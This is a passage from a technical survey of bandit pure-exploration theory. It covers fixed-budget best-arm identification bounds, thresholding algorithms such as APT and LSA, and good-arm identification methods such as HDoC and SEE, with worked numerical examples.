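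*On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) uses a version of their construction with evenly spaced means to show where the logarithm comes from. In a baseline problem, arm 1 is best and every other arm k lies kΔ below it. In problem j, arm j instead lies jΔ above arm 1, and nothing else changes. Problems with higher j are easier because the best arm is further ahead of the rest, and H is roughly 1/(jΔ²). The algorithm makes a mistake in problem j if arm j's rewards look as they would in the baseline. To make this as unlikely as exp(−T/H), the algorithm has to give arm j a share of the pulls of order 1/j whenever the data look like the baseline. The required shares add up to roughly 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which grows as ln K. With many arms, no division of the budget can provide them all, so on at least one problem the exponent falls short by a factor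 of order log K.

The hardest problems in this respect have many arms close to the best one, so that H2 is of the same order as H. On those, Successive Rejects has the best possible rate up to a constant, but the constant is large. With 400 in the exponent, the lower bound rules out a rate of exp(−T/H) only when ln K exceeds 400, so it shows how the loss grows with K but not how large the loss is for 10 or 100 arms. Degenne also notes that the proof covers only algorithms that return the arm with the highest sample mean, which Successive Rejects need not do. Degenne's own result does not have this restriction. Some fixed-budget problems avoid the logarithmic factor. For sorting arms as above or below a known threshold, there is an algorithm whose bound matches the lower bound without that factor.

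### The static oracle

A sharper way to judge an algorithm is to compare it, problem by problem, with the static oracle. The oracle knows the means, chooses the best fixed proportions w before sampling starts, and names the arm with the highest sample mean at the end. (The same device can serve as a benchmark for dividing responses among queries with known pass rates.) Its error probability falls as exp(−T·Γ), where

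Γ(μ) = max over w of min over λ of Σₐ wₐ·d(λₐ, μₐ),

and λ ranges over the problems with a different best arm. This is the fixed-confidence formula for 1/T* with the arguments of the divergence d swapped. In the fixed-confidence setting, d(μₐ, λₐ) measures how fast rewards from the true problem rule out an alternative. Here, d(λₐ, μₐ) measures how unlikely the true arms are to produce rewards that look like the alternative's. For normally distributed rewards with equal variances, the order makes no difference and Γ = 1/T*.

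An algorithm that always returns arm 1 beats the oracle on any problem where arm 1 is best, because it never makes a mistake there. Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, asked whether fixed-budget identification has a complexity. This would be an exponent for each problem that no algorithm in some broad class can exceed and that a single algorithm attains on every problem. The fixed-confidence setting has a complexity of this kind, which Track-and-Stop attains. Degenne proved that if the class includes all fixed-proportion strategies, the only possible candidate is the static oracle's exponent. The remaining question is whether a single algorithm can attain that exponent on every problem without knowing the means.

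For two arms with normal rewards and known variances, Kaufmann and colleagues showed that the ideal sampling proportions depend only on the standard deviations, so an algorithm can use them without knowing the means. It pulls the arms in the ratio σ₁ to σ₂, or equally often if the variances are equal.

For two arms with rewards of 0 or 1, the ideal proportions depend on the means, and Degenne proved that no algorithm matches the oracle on every problem. But the loss can be tiny. With means of 0.5 and 0.1, the oracle gives about 54% of the pulls to the better arm, and an equal split achieves more than 99% of the oracle's exponent. For normal rewards with variance 1, Degenne's result establishes a loss only when there are more than e^(80/3) arms, or about 380 billion.

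Goldberger closed the gap between these cases in July 2026 by proving that no algorithm matches the oracle everywhere when there are three or more arms. The construction is easiest to follow with three. Take a very large number M and a baseline problem with means of 0, −1 and −M³, in which arm 1 is best. Two other problems can produce data that look like the baseline:

- In the near problem, arm 1 moves down by √M and arm 2 moves up by √M, so arm 2 is best. Arm 3 is so far behind that the oracle spends almost nothing on it.
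- In the far problem, only arm 3 moves, to a position far above the other two, which are then almost equally far behind it.

When the data look like the baseline, the algorithm has to return arm 1, or it would fail on the baseline itself. It can therefore limit its errors on the other two problems only by pulling the arms that would reveal them often enough. To match the oracle on the near problem, it must use all its pulls on arms 1 and 2. To match it on the far problem, it must give at least 1/(1 + √2)², or 17%, of its pulls to arm 3. Together these requirements add up to 117% of the available pulls. The best compromise scales both down by the same factor, which leaves 1/1.17, or about 85%, of the oracle's exponent.

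Each additional arm j adds 1/(1 + √(j − 1))² to the requirement. With 10 arms, the total is 180%, so on some problem the exponent is at most 0.55 of the oracle's, and the algorithm needs at least 1.8 times as many pulls to reach the same small error probability. Goldberger gives a simpler but weaker formula, 1/(1 + ln(K)/8), which is 0.88 for 3 arms and 0.78 for 10. The result holds for any one-parameter natural exponential family, such as arms with rewards of 0 or 1, or normal arms with known variance. To extend it, Goldberger shrinks all the means toward a single point, where the divergence is nearly proportional to the squared distance, as it is for normal rewards.

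Following the oracle's proportions as the estimates improve does not solve the problem. Komiyama, Jang and Honda (2025), in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, explain that the sample means sometimes change drastically late in a run, leaving the past pulls badly divided among the arms. Such runs are exponentially rare, so they hardly affect the average stopping time, which is what matters with fixed confidence. But errors with a fixed budget are also exponentially rare, and these runs can account for most of them. They also report that algorithms that are optimal on every problem with fixed confidence can do arbitrarily badly with a fixed budget.

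### Choosing a rule

Which of the schedules above is best depends on the problem. For eight arms with normal rewards of variance 1, the table gives the number c for which the error probability falls as exp(−c·Δ²·T) when T is large. In the first case, all seven suboptimal arms have gap Δ. In the second, one has gap Δ and the other six have much larger gaps. The calculation for Sequential Halving assumes that the algorithm ranks arms on all their rewards so far.

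| Rule | Seven rivals at gap Δ | One rival at gap Δ, six far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Successive Rejects | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| Sequential Halving | 0.017 | 0.073 |
| Static oracle | 0.038 | 0.125 |

The order of the three practical rules reverses. With seven close rivals, Sequential Halving is weakest at its first cut, when it drops half of the arms after giving each one only a twenty-fourth of the budget. With one close rival, early cuts add almost no risk of error and leave more pulls for comparing the best arm with that rival. These rankings apply to large budgets and can change at smaller ones. In one of Audibert and colleagues' simulations, Successive Rejects still beat uniform allocation with 2,000 pulls when 19 rivals were tied at a gap of 0.1.

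Qin also asked whether any other rule is at least as good as uniform allocation on every problem. Goldberger reports two later answers. Wang and colleagues proved in 2024 that no rule dominates uniform allocation when there are two arms with rewards of 0 or 1. In 2025, Imbens and colleagues constructed an elimination algorithm that dominates uniform allocation when there are three or more arms with normally distributed rewards and equal variances.

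Another aim is to achieve the best worst-case performance relative to a chosen measure of difficulty, such as H. By this standard, Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving are optimal up to a constant factor, but both require T in advance. Komiyama and colleagues' Almost Tracking does not, so it suits experiments that may end without warning. After each batch of pulls, it calculates target proportions from the sample means and divides the next batch among all arms below their targets, instead of giving every pull to the one furthest below. It keeps all the rewards it has collected, and it outperformed Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving in tests on artificial problems and real data, including film ratings.

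No such guarantee makes a rule best on every problem, so the choice of rule depends on which problems the user expects. If there are likely to be a few strong candidates among many weak ones, the user has good reason to eliminate candidates early. If most candidates are likely to be close in quality, slower elimination is safer. When any of the close candidates would do, the error probability is the wrong measure to optimise.

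## Sorting arms above and below a threshold

In a thresholding bandit, the user supplies a threshold μ₀, and the algorithm has T pulls to sort the arms by whether their means are above or below it. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare best-arm identification to a contest, where an arm's result depends on how the others do, and thresholding to an exam, where every arm faces the same known pass mark and any number can pass. For example, a factory owner might want to keep every machine that earns more than it costs to run.

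The best arm in a set can be easy to find even when the arms are hard to sort around a threshold. For example, three arms give rewards of 0 or 1, with means of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The best arm leads by 0.3, and the sum of inverse squared gaps, which measures difficulty, is about 24. With a threshold of 0.5, the middle arm is only 0.1 above it, and the sum using each arm's gap to the threshold is 117.

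Exact sorting can be impractical, since an arm with a mean of 0.501 might take millions of pulls to classify against a threshold of 0.5. Locatelli and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance ε. The algorithm must accept every arm whose mean is at least μ₀ + ε and reject every arm whose mean is below μ₀ − ε. For arms in between, either answer counts as correct. The loss is 1 if the algorithm makes any mistake and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is the probability of a mistake. Setting ε to 0 gives the exact problem.

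The gap of arm i and the difficulty of the whole problem are

Δᵢ = |μᵢ − μ₀| + ε and H = Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ².

Because the gap includes ε, no arm can add more than 1/ε² to H, however close it is to the threshold.

### Dividing the pulls

Suppose first that the algorithm knows the gaps but not which side of the threshold each arm is on, and that ε = 0. If arm i gets Nᵢ pulls, then by Hoeffding's inequality its sample mean falls on the wrong side with probability at most exp(−2NᵢΔᵢ²). When the budget is large, the probability of any mistake depends mainly on the arm with the smallest NᵢΔᵢ². Moving pulls to that arm from the others lowers the risk until NᵢΔᵢ² is the same for every arm. The ideal number of pulls is therefore

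Nᵢ = T/(H·Δᵢ²).

In the example, the values of 1/Δᵢ² are 6.25, 100 and 11.1, so the ideal shares of pulls are about 5%, 85% and 10%, with the largest share going to the borderline arm. With 200 pulls, the probability of misclassifying any arm is about 0.5% under these shares, compared with about 5% under uniform allocation.

The algorithm that Locatelli and colleagues propose, APT (Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding), follows the same principle with estimated gaps. It pulls each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the smallest index

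√Nᵢ·Δ̂ᵢ, where Δ̂ᵢ = |μ̂ᵢ − μ₀| + ε

and μ̂ᵢ is the arm's sample mean. When the pulls run out, it accepts every arm whose sample mean is at least μ₀. (Zuo and Zhu later adapted this rule to language-model queries.)

Suppose that the three arms have had 10, 60 and 15 pulls, and that their sample means equal the true means. Their indices are 1.26, 0.77 and 1.16, so APT pulls the middle arm next. If the sample means stay the same, it keeps pulling that arm until the arm's total reaches about 135 pulls.

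APT eventually samples an arm again even if its early rewards made its gap look too wide. While the arm is not being sampled, its index stays fixed and the indices of the others tend to rise, until its index is the smallest again.

### What the bounds guarantee

Locatelli and colleagues prove that APT's probability of any mistake is at most

exp(−T/(64R²H) + 2·ln(K(ln T + 1))),

where R is the noise scale, the width of the normal distribution in the sub-Gaussian condition. For rewards between 0 and 1, R is at most 1/2.

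The proof covers runs in which every sample mean stays within a suitable distance of its true mean. At least one arm must get at least half its ideal number of pulls, because the ideal numbers add up to the total budget. When APT pulled that arm for the last time, every other arm had an index at least as high, so each had already received at least an eighth of its ideal number. That is enough to put each sample mean on the correct side of the threshold.

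They also prove a lower bound, for arms with normal rewards of variance 1. It covers even algorithms that know every gap in advance and only have to find out which side each arm is on. Consider the problem in which all K arms are above the threshold, and the K problems in which exactly one arm is below it by the same distance. Since the ideal numbers of pulls add up to T, at least one arm must receive no more than its ideal number. If that arm is really the one below the threshold, its rewards can still look as if it were above. On at least one of these problems, every algorithm therefore errs with probability at least

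exp(−3T/H − 4·ln(12K(ln T + 1))).

When T is large, both bounds are of order exp(−cT/H). For variance 1, c is 1/64 in the upper bound and 3 in the lower bound, a ratio of 192. In the example with three arms, the upper bound does not fall to 5% until T is about 19,000, although 200 pulls divided well among the arms bring the error probability far below 5%.

Part of the difference comes from the proof. In *Online Sign Identification*, Ouhamma, Degenne and colleagues (2021) raised the exponent of the upper bound from T/(64R²H) to T/(8R²H) for a version of APT that takes its final labels from the round in which the smallest index was highest. Their bound falls to 5% in the example after about 3,100 pulls. Its exponent is still only a quarter of the one that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the ideal division.

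Simulations suggest that APT works well with much smaller budgets. Locatelli and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations on each of three sets of ten arms, with up to 500 pulls and a tolerance of 0.1. Only a version of UCB-E with its exploration rate set from the true value of H did better than APT. When they made that rate four times too low or 256 times too high, UCB-E did about as badly as uniform allocation.

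### Why APT needs no tuning and avoids the log K penalty

APT pulls the arm that is furthest behind relative to its ideal number of pulls, T/(H·Δᵢ²). T, H and the noise scale R are the same for every arm, so they don't affect which arm that is. The user can therefore run APT without specifying any of them and stop it at any time.

The rule treats all arms as equally noisy, but rewards of 0 or 1 vary less when the mean is near 0 or 1. Accounting for this with Kullback-Leibler divergences changes the ideal shares in the example only slightly, to about 4%, 88% and 8%.

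Fixed-budget best-arm identification has a log K penalty because raising one arm to the top changes the gaps of all the others, and therefore changes H and the ideal shares of pulls. Moving an arm to the same distance on the other side of a known threshold leaves every gap and H unchanged. All K + 1 problems in the lower bound therefore have the same ideal shares, so one allocation suits them all. The number of arms still appears in APT's guarantee, but only in a term added to the exponent, which matters less as T grows.

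Locatelli and colleagues confirm this explanation with a result on best-arm identification. If the user knows the highest mean μ*, APT can find the best arm by using μ* as the threshold, setting ε = 0, and returning the arm it has pulled most. The error probability is then of order exp(−T/(36R²H)), with no log K in the exponent. Carpentier and Locatelli's lower bound shows that this is impossible in general without knowing μ*. The same algorithm keeps cumulative regret low, so knowing μ* removes the conflict Bubeck and colleagues proved between collecting reward and finding the best arm.

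Knowing the threshold does not make every question about it cheap. Degenne studied the question of whether all arms are above the threshold or at least one is below. If exactly one arm is below, the static oracle, which knows the means, spends almost all its pulls on that arm. An algorithm that does not know which arm it is may need up to K times as many pulls, and no algorithm has a better worst-case ratio than uniform allocation. Sorting is different because every arm needs a label, so even the oracle has to sample them all. (Stopping after the first good arm is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

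### An arm exactly at the threshold

If the example had a fourth arm with a mean of exactly 0.5 and ε stayed at 0, that arm would be good by the usual convention. However, no amount of sampling could establish this. The arm's gap would be zero, so H would be infinite and the upper bound would give no guarantee.

APT nevertheless spends almost the whole budget on it. After N pulls, the arm's sample mean typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.5/√N, so its index stays around 0.5 however large N becomes. The other arms are pulled again only when this index happens to rise above theirs. Even over 10,000 pulls it seldom exceeds 1.5. The arm with mean 0.6 reaches that level after about 225 pulls, and the other two reach it after 25 or fewer. Well over 95% of the pulls therefore go to an arm that the algorithm will classify no better than a coin toss, and a larger budget hardly improves the labels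 of the other three.

Any other allocation of samples would do little to reduce the expected loss. If a single mistake counts as complete failure and one arm is exactly at the threshold, the failure probability is about one half however well the algorithm sorts the other arms. With five such arms, it is about 97%.

A positive tolerance helps, but APT still uses many of its pulls on the borderline arm. With ε = 0.1, both answers for that arm count as correct, yet its share of the ideal pulls is 74%. The algorithm needs many samples to distinguish a mean of 0.5, where a mistake is not penalized, from a mean of 0.6, where it is.

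The tolerance ε is also hard to choose, because the best value depends on both the arms and the budget. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) points out that a large ε stops APT from wasting a small budget on arms too close to the threshold to classify. With a large budget, though, it keeps APT from sampling those arms enough to classify them.

### Counting the mistakes

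Tao and colleagues use a different loss, the expected number of misclassified arms, which they call aggregate regret. Their example is a crowdsourcing project that buys a limited number of yes-or-no votes on many items and labels each item by majority. A few items may be so ambiguous that voters split evenly. The organiser will probably get some of those wrong, but still benefits from labelling the rest correctly. Under this loss, an arm exactly at the threshold adds about half a mistake to the total, and pulls on the other arms can still reduce the loss.

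This changes the ideal division of the budget. One more pull of arm i lowers its error bound by about 2Δᵢ²·exp(−2NᵢΔᵢ²), and the ideal division makes this reduction equal for all arms that receive pulls. For a very small gap, even the first pull achieves almost nothing, so the arm may get none. Tao and colleagues derive the condition

NᵢΔᵢ² + ln(1/Δᵢ) = Φ,

where Φ is a constant that depends on the budget, and arms with ln(1/Δᵢ) above Φ receive no pulls.

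Suppose the fourth arm has a mean of 0.51. Dividing the pulls so that NᵢΔᵢ² is equal across arms would give this arm 99% of any budget. If the aim is instead to reduce the number of mistakes, the fourth arm should get no pulls until the other three have had about 290 in total. By then, the error bounds for those three add up to about 1.2%. Reducing the fourth arm's bound to 5% would take about 15,000 pulls of that arm.

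As the pull budget T grows, harder arms become worth sampling. Ouhamma and colleagues plot the ideal division of 500 pulls among 50 arms on both sides of a threshold, and the curve is M-shaped. Arms at moderate distances from the threshold get the most pulls, while arms far from it need few and those closest to it are not worth pulling.

An algorithm that does not know the gaps can only approximate this division. Tao and colleagues' Logarithmic-Sample Algorithm (LSA) pulls the arm with the smallest value of

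α·NᵢΔ̂ᵢ² + ½·ln Nᵢ,

where Δ̂ᵢ is the distance between the sample mean and the threshold, without a tolerance, and α is a constant. The first term is the square of APT's index, multiplied by α. The second replaces ln(1/Δᵢ) in the ideal condition. Using the estimated gap there would be dangerous, because a sample mean that happened to land very close to the threshold would make the logarithm enormous and could exclude the arm for good.

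If an arm is exactly at the threshold, its first term stays small but its second keeps growing, so the algorithm regularly returns to the other arms. The number of times it pulls them grows roughly in proportion to ln T, and their error probabilities fall as a power of the budget. Under APT with ε = 0, that number grows only with ln(ln T), which is almost constant in practice.

LSA still gives the borderline arm most of a large budget. Ouhamma and colleagues prove that some of this waste is unavoidable. An arm very close to the threshold and one at a moderate distance can produce similar rewards for a long time, so an algorithm that soon stopped pulling the first would also pull the second too little. If an algorithm's expected number of mistakes is nearly as low as the ideal division allows on problems with moderate gaps, it must spend a fixed fraction of its pulls on arms that turn out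 to be too close to the threshold to classify reliably. Only an algorithm that already knew the means could give these arms as few pulls as the M-shaped ideal division does.

Tao and colleagues ran each experimental setting 5,000 times and found that LSA had its clearest advantage when some arms were close to the threshold. In one such setting, the threshold was 0.5, five arms had means of 0.45 and five had means of 0.505. LSA, with α fixed at 1.35 throughout, made fewer mistakes at almost every budget than uniform allocation, APT with four tolerances and several other methods. On an easier set of arms, APT with a tolerance of 0.025 or 0.05 did about as well as LSA.

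### Adapting to luck as well as to the gaps

Ouhamma and colleagues also found that adaptive algorithms can beat the best division of pulls fixed in advance, even one chosen with full knowledge of the gaps. They simulated 100 arms with normal rewards of variance 1, means of either 1 or −1, and a threshold of 0. All the gaps are equal, so the best fixed division is uniform, but APT and LSA made far fewer mistakes. They conjecture that when an arm's early rewards happen to be clear, an adaptive algorithm can spend the remaining pulls on arms whose rewards have been ambiguous.

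Their artificial example shows how large this benefit can be. Each arm returns either 0 or a fixed non-zero amount, with equal probability, and the task is to determine whether that amount is positive or negative, so one non-zero reward is enough. With ten arms and 40 pulls, uniform allocation samples each arm four times and makes 0.31 mistakes on average, because some arms return only zeros. An algorithm that takes the arms in turn and stops sampling each one after its first non-zero reward has only a 0.03% chance of leaving any arm unsettled. A language-model query with an exact verifier is much the same, because one correct response settles it.

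This is consistent with Degenne's result that, with normal rewards, no algorithm can improve on the static oracle's exponent by a fixed factor on every problem. That result allows large gains on particular problems, and it concerns the probability of making any mistake in the limit of large budgets. The artificial example also falls outside its assumptions, because a single reward in that example can rule out an alternative completely. When Ouhamma and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had explained the gains with normal rewards theoretically.

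### Arms that carry information about each other

In all of these algorithms, pulling an arm gives information only about that arm. Sorting can take far fewer pulls when relationships between arms are known. *LinearAPT* (2024) extends APT to arms whose means follow a linear model with unknown parameters, so rewards from one arm also help to estimate the others. The paper gives an upper bound on the loss with a fixed budget.

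Knowing the order of the arms is even more useful. In *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (Varude, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), the arms are ranked by mean in advance, as drug doses might be, and the task is to find the lowest-ranked arm that reaches the threshold. The lower bound on long-run cumulative regret depends only on that arm and the one just below it, however many others there are. The reason, which also applies to pure exploration, is that once an algorithm has established that one arm is below the threshold, every lower-ranked arm must be below it too.

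## Finding one or a few good arms

Many users do not need to sort every arm. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (Kano, Honda and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a shop that recommends products by email. The shop wants to find a few products that sell well enough to justify the advertising, and to find them soon, because customers' tastes change.

An arm is good if its mean reward is at least the threshold μ₀. A single high reward does not make an arm good, which matters when the arms are language-model queries (see the next section). The algorithms below are mainly for the fixed-confidence setting.

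### Four tasks

Four tasks in the literature sound alike:

- Good arm identification: output good arms one after another, each as soon as it is confirmed, and stop when none is left.
- 1-identification: name one good arm, or report that there is none.
- ε-best-arm identification: name one arm whose mean is within ε of the highest.
- Finding all ε-good arms: name every arm whose mean is within ε of the highest.

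The first two tasks compare each arm's mean with a known threshold, while the last two compare it with the highest mean, which the algorithm has to estimate. Kano and colleagues prefer a threshold for the shop because even its best-selling product may sell too rarely to cover the cost of advertising.

Suppose four arms have normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and means of 0.9 (A), 0.8 (B), 0.55 (C) and 0.2 (D). The threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.15. When δ is very small, the minimum average number of pulls is the figure in the table multiplied by ln(1/δ). The figures follow from a formula in *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers* (Degenne and Koolen, 2019), which extends Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound to questions with several correct answers. For such questions, the minimum depends on the correct answer that takes the fewest pulls to establish.

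| Task | Correct answer | Pulls per unit of ln(1/δ) | Ideal division of pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output all good arms | A, B and C | 857 | 93% to C |
| Name one good arm | A, B or C | 12.5 | All to A |
| Name one arm within 0.15 of the best | A or B | 140 | 46% each to A and B |
| Name all arms within 0.15 of the best | A and B | 3,260 | 49% each to A and B |

To name one good arm, the algorithm only has to establish that A is above 0.5, whatever the other means are. To output all the good arms, it must also determine whether C is above 0.5, and C is only 0.05 above it, although the algorithm can output A and B long before that. To show that A is within 0.15 of the best arm, it must also sample B to rule out that B is more than 0.15 better than A. Naming all the arms within 0.15 of the best requires the most samples of these tasks. The cut-off is 0.75, which is 0.15 below A's mean, and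 B is only 0.05 above it.

### The dilemma of confidence

An algorithm that needs one good arm does not know at first that it should concentrate on A. Suppose C does well by chance in the first few pulls. Confirming C takes about 800·ln(1/δ) pulls and confirming A takes 12.5·ln(1/δ), but finding A requires pulling arms that currently look worse. Kano and colleagues call this the exploration-exploitation dilemma of confidence. Exploitation means pulling the current favourite to become surer that it is good, while exploration means pulling other arms that may be easier to confirm.

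The algorithm can use much narrower confidence intervals to choose which arm to pull next than to accept an arm as its answer. Concentrating on the wrong arm for a while only wastes pulls, whereas accepting a bad arm makes the answer wrong, and the probability of this must stay below δ.

HDoC (Hybrid algorithm for the Dilemma of Confidence), the algorithm that Kano and colleagues propose, does this. For rewards of 0 or 1, it has four steps:

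1. Pull every arm once.
2. Among the remaining arms, pull the one with the highest μ̂ᵢ + √(ln t/(2Nᵢ)), where μ̂ᵢ is the arm's sample mean, Nᵢ its number of pulls and t the total number of pulls.
3. For that arm, calculate the half-width w = √(ln(4KNᵢ²/δ)/(2Nᵢ)). If μ̂ᵢ − w is at least μ₀, output the arm as good and remove it. If μ̂ᵢ + w is below μ₀, remove it as bad.
4. Go back to step 2 until no arms remain.

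Step 2 is the UCB rule, which pulls weak arms only about ln t times. That is enough because the algorithm only has to confirm that an arm is good, not that it is the best. The arm with the highest mean is the easiest to confirm as good.

The time until HDoC outputs its first few good arms is roughly proportional to ln(1/δ), so ln t is of order ln ln(1/δ), which grows very slowly. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ln(1/δ) is 23 and ln ln(1/δ) is only 3.1. To output λ good arms, HDoC needs on the order of

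(λ·ln(1/δ) + (K − λ)·ln ln(1/δ) + K·ln(K/Δ)) / Δ²

pulls, where Δ is the smallest gap to the threshold or half the smallest difference between neighbouring means, whichever is less. Only the λ arms it outputs have to pass the strict test in step 3, so ln(1/δ) is multiplied by λ and not by K.

No algorithm can avoid the λ strict tests. If there are m good arms, numbered from the best down, Kano and colleagues prove that outputting λ of them takes on average at least

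Σ ln(1/(2δ))/d(μᵢ, μ₀) − m/d(μ_λ, μ₀)

pulls, where the sum covers the best λ arms and d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For very small δ, HDoC's cost is at most ln(1/δ) times the sum of 1/(2Δᵢ²) over the same arms, which is close to this minimum. If arms A to D paid 0 or 1, the first output would take at least 2.7·ln(1/δ) pulls, and HDoC would take at most 3.1·ln(1/δ).

Kano and colleagues compare HDoC with two adaptations of older algorithms. LUCB-G uses the strict half-width w in step 2 as well, and APT-G uses APT's rule. Both pull every arm on the order of ln(1/δ) times. APT-G is especially unsuited to finding a first good arm quickly, because it concentrates on the arms hardest to classify.

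The ranking of the algorithms can differ at the start of a run. *lil'HDoC* (Tsai, Tsai and Lin, 2024) modifies HDoC for arms very close to the threshold. The modified version pulls each arm several times at the start, then uses an acceptance interval whose width depends on ln ln Nᵢ instead of ln Nᵢ. In a test on six arms with means from 0.001 to 0.007 and a threshold of 0.004, it classified all six with 43% fewer pulls than HDoC. LUCB-G was the fastest to output one good arm, with half as many pulls as HDoC, but it needed more than twice as many as HDoC to reach the second.

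When several good arms are tied for best, Δ is zero and HDoC's bound becomes infinite. The algorithm itself also slows down, because UCB sampling tends to divide its pulls about equally among tied leaders. With 20 equally good arms, HDoC would bring most of them close to acceptance before it output the first.

### When no arm is good

In 1-identification, the algorithm stops when it finds one good arm or concludes that there is none. Li and Cheung (2025), in *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, call a problem positive if the highest mean is above the threshold and negative if it is below. They exclude problems where the highest mean equals the threshold.

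Negative problems require many more pulls. Suppose that 100 arms have normal rewards with variance 1 and means 0.2 below the threshold. Before answering "none", the algorithm must sample every arm enough to rule out that its mean is above the threshold. This takes about (2/Δᵢ²)·ln(1/δ) = 50·ln(1/δ) pulls per arm, or 5,000·ln(1/δ) in total. If at least one arm were instead 0.2 above the threshold, the algorithm would only have to confirm one such arm, and the part of the total that grows with ln(1/δ) would be only 50·ln(1/δ).

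A user could solve 1-identification by adding an artificial arm whose reward is always μ₀ and then looking for the best arm. The answer would be correct, but the algorithm would waste pulls on separating good arms from each other, and it would never finish if two good arms were tied for best.

Track-and-Stop has a related problem when two arms are equally good. The ideal division gives all the pulls to either one, but the algorithm's target keeps switching between them as the estimates fluctuate, so it samples both. If it splits the pulls equally, evidence for each arm builds up half as fast and the run takes twice as long.

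Degenne and Koolen's Sticky Track-and-Stop lists the possible answers in a fixed order so that it will settle on one. It also maintains a confidence region of plausible means. At each step, it picks the first answer on the list that would be the easiest to establish for some means in the region, and samples the arms in the ideal proportions for that answer. The choice stops changing once the region is small enough. The algorithm is optimal as δ approaches 0, on both positive and negative problems, but the known bounds at ordinary δ are loose. Li and Cheung (2025) also leave it out of their experiments because its speed depends heavily on the good arm's place in the list.

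*An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (Jourdan and Réda, 2023) proposes a simpler rule, APGAI, which requires neither δ nor a budget. It always pulls the arm with the largest √Nᵢ·(μ̂ᵢ − μ₀). If any sample mean is above the threshold, the pulled arm has the strongest evidence of being good and is the algorithm's current answer. Otherwise, the pulled arm has the weakest evidence of being bad, and the current answer is "none". With a suitable stopping rule and normal rewards, APGAI is optimal on negative problems as δ approaches 0.

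On positive problems, APGAI can keep pulling an arm only 0.01 above the threshold because further pulls strengthen its lead, while a far better arm that started badly gets no more pulls. The guarantee therefore contains the inverse squared gaps of all the good arms, not just the easiest one. Li and Cheung give an extreme example with two arms, one good and the other with a reward of exactly μ₀ on every pull. If the good arm's first reward is below μ₀, APGAI pulls the other arm forever. When the good arm's rewards are normal with variance 1 and a mean 0.2 above the threshold, this happens with probability 42%. Jourdan and Réda's analysis excludes arms exactly at the threshold.

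Li and Cheung's own algorithm in that paper, SEE (Sequential-Exploration-Exploitation), separates the search from the confirmation. It works in phases with growing limits on the number of pulls:

1. Search all the arms with a UCB rule at a loose error tolerance, which is 1/3 in the first phase, 1/9 in the second and so on, until one arm looks good, all look bad or the limit is reached.
2. If an arm looks good, pull it repeatedly and test it at the required δ, using only rewards from these confirmation pulls. Accept it if it passes. If it has not passed when the limit is reached, start the next phase.
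3. If all the arms look bad, report "none" only if the phase's tolerance is already below δ/3. Otherwise, start the next phase.

The limits prevent an unlucky search or a wrongly favoured arm from stalling the algorithm forever. On positive problems, SEE needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/Δ₁² pulls to confirm an arm, where Δ₁ is the best arm's gap, plus a number of search pulls that does not depend on δ. This total is optimal up to logarithmic factors when exactly one arm is good, and SEE is similarly close to optimal when no arm is good.

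In Li and Cheung's simulations, SEE was the fastest method on negative problems and on problems with 200 arms when a quarter, half or all of them were good. With 50 arms or fewer, adapted versions of Track-and-Stop and of a randomised method called Murphy Sampling were faster on most positive problems, although neither has a useful proven bound for this task.

### Why many good arms help

The 2025 bounds left a gap when several arms are good, a case in which the search should intuitively be easier. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) makes this precise. If m of K arms are good, a random selection of K/m arms contains one good arm on average, so the algorithm can ignore the rest. When the good arms all have the same mean and the others are all ε below it, finding any k good arms takes on the order of k·(K/m)/ε² pulls. If half of the arms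 are good, the number of pulls needed to find one does not grow with K.

Standard bounds for ε-best-arm identification show no such saving because they include the samples needed to prove that the chosen arm is within ε of the best. An unsampled arm might be far better than the chosen one, so the algorithm must sample every arm before it can certify its choice. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson distinguish this verifiable sample complexity from unverifiable sample complexity, which counts only the pulls until the algorithm recommends a suitable arm and recommends only suitable arms from then on.

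Finding a good arm can take far fewer samples than certifying one. They simulated a *New Yorker* caption contest with 9,061 captions as arms and readers' votes of funny or not funny as rewards. LUCB needed several million votes to certify a caption within about 0.32 of the best, a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1. For many values of ε, their own algorithm settled on an ε-good caption orders of magnitude sooner than LUCB, but did not certify it.

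When the threshold μ₀ is known, an algorithm can certify that an arm is good without sampling the others, because it only needs the lower end of that arm's confidence interval to be above μ₀. On a positive problem, it can therefore search a small group of arms and still stop with a guarantee.

The right group size depends on how many arms are good, which is unknown, and on how good they are. A small group may contain only an arm barely above the threshold, while a larger one takes longer to search but may contain an arm that is much easier to confirm. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson's algorithm opens random groups of 2, 4, 8 and more arms over time and takes turns among them, but it cannot report that no arm is good.

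### Bounds for any number of good arms

In their 2026 paper, Li and Cheung combine such groups with SEE and obtain upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors on every 1-identification problem, positive or negative. Number the arms from best to worst, let m be the number above the threshold, and let Δⱼ be the gap of arm j. The search cost is

H(j) = (1/j)·Σₐ 1/max{(μⱼ − μₐ)², (μₐ − μ₀)²},

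where the sum covers all K arms. For each arm a, the formula takes the larger of its distance from arm j and its distance from the threshold, and adds up the inverse squares. It then divides by j, because the search can stop at any of the j best arms. The cost of a positive problem is, up to constants and logarithms,

the minimum, over j from 1 to m, of ln(1/δ)/Δⱼ² + H(j).

The first term is the number of samples needed to confirm that an arm is at least as good as arm j, and the second is the number needed to find such an arm.

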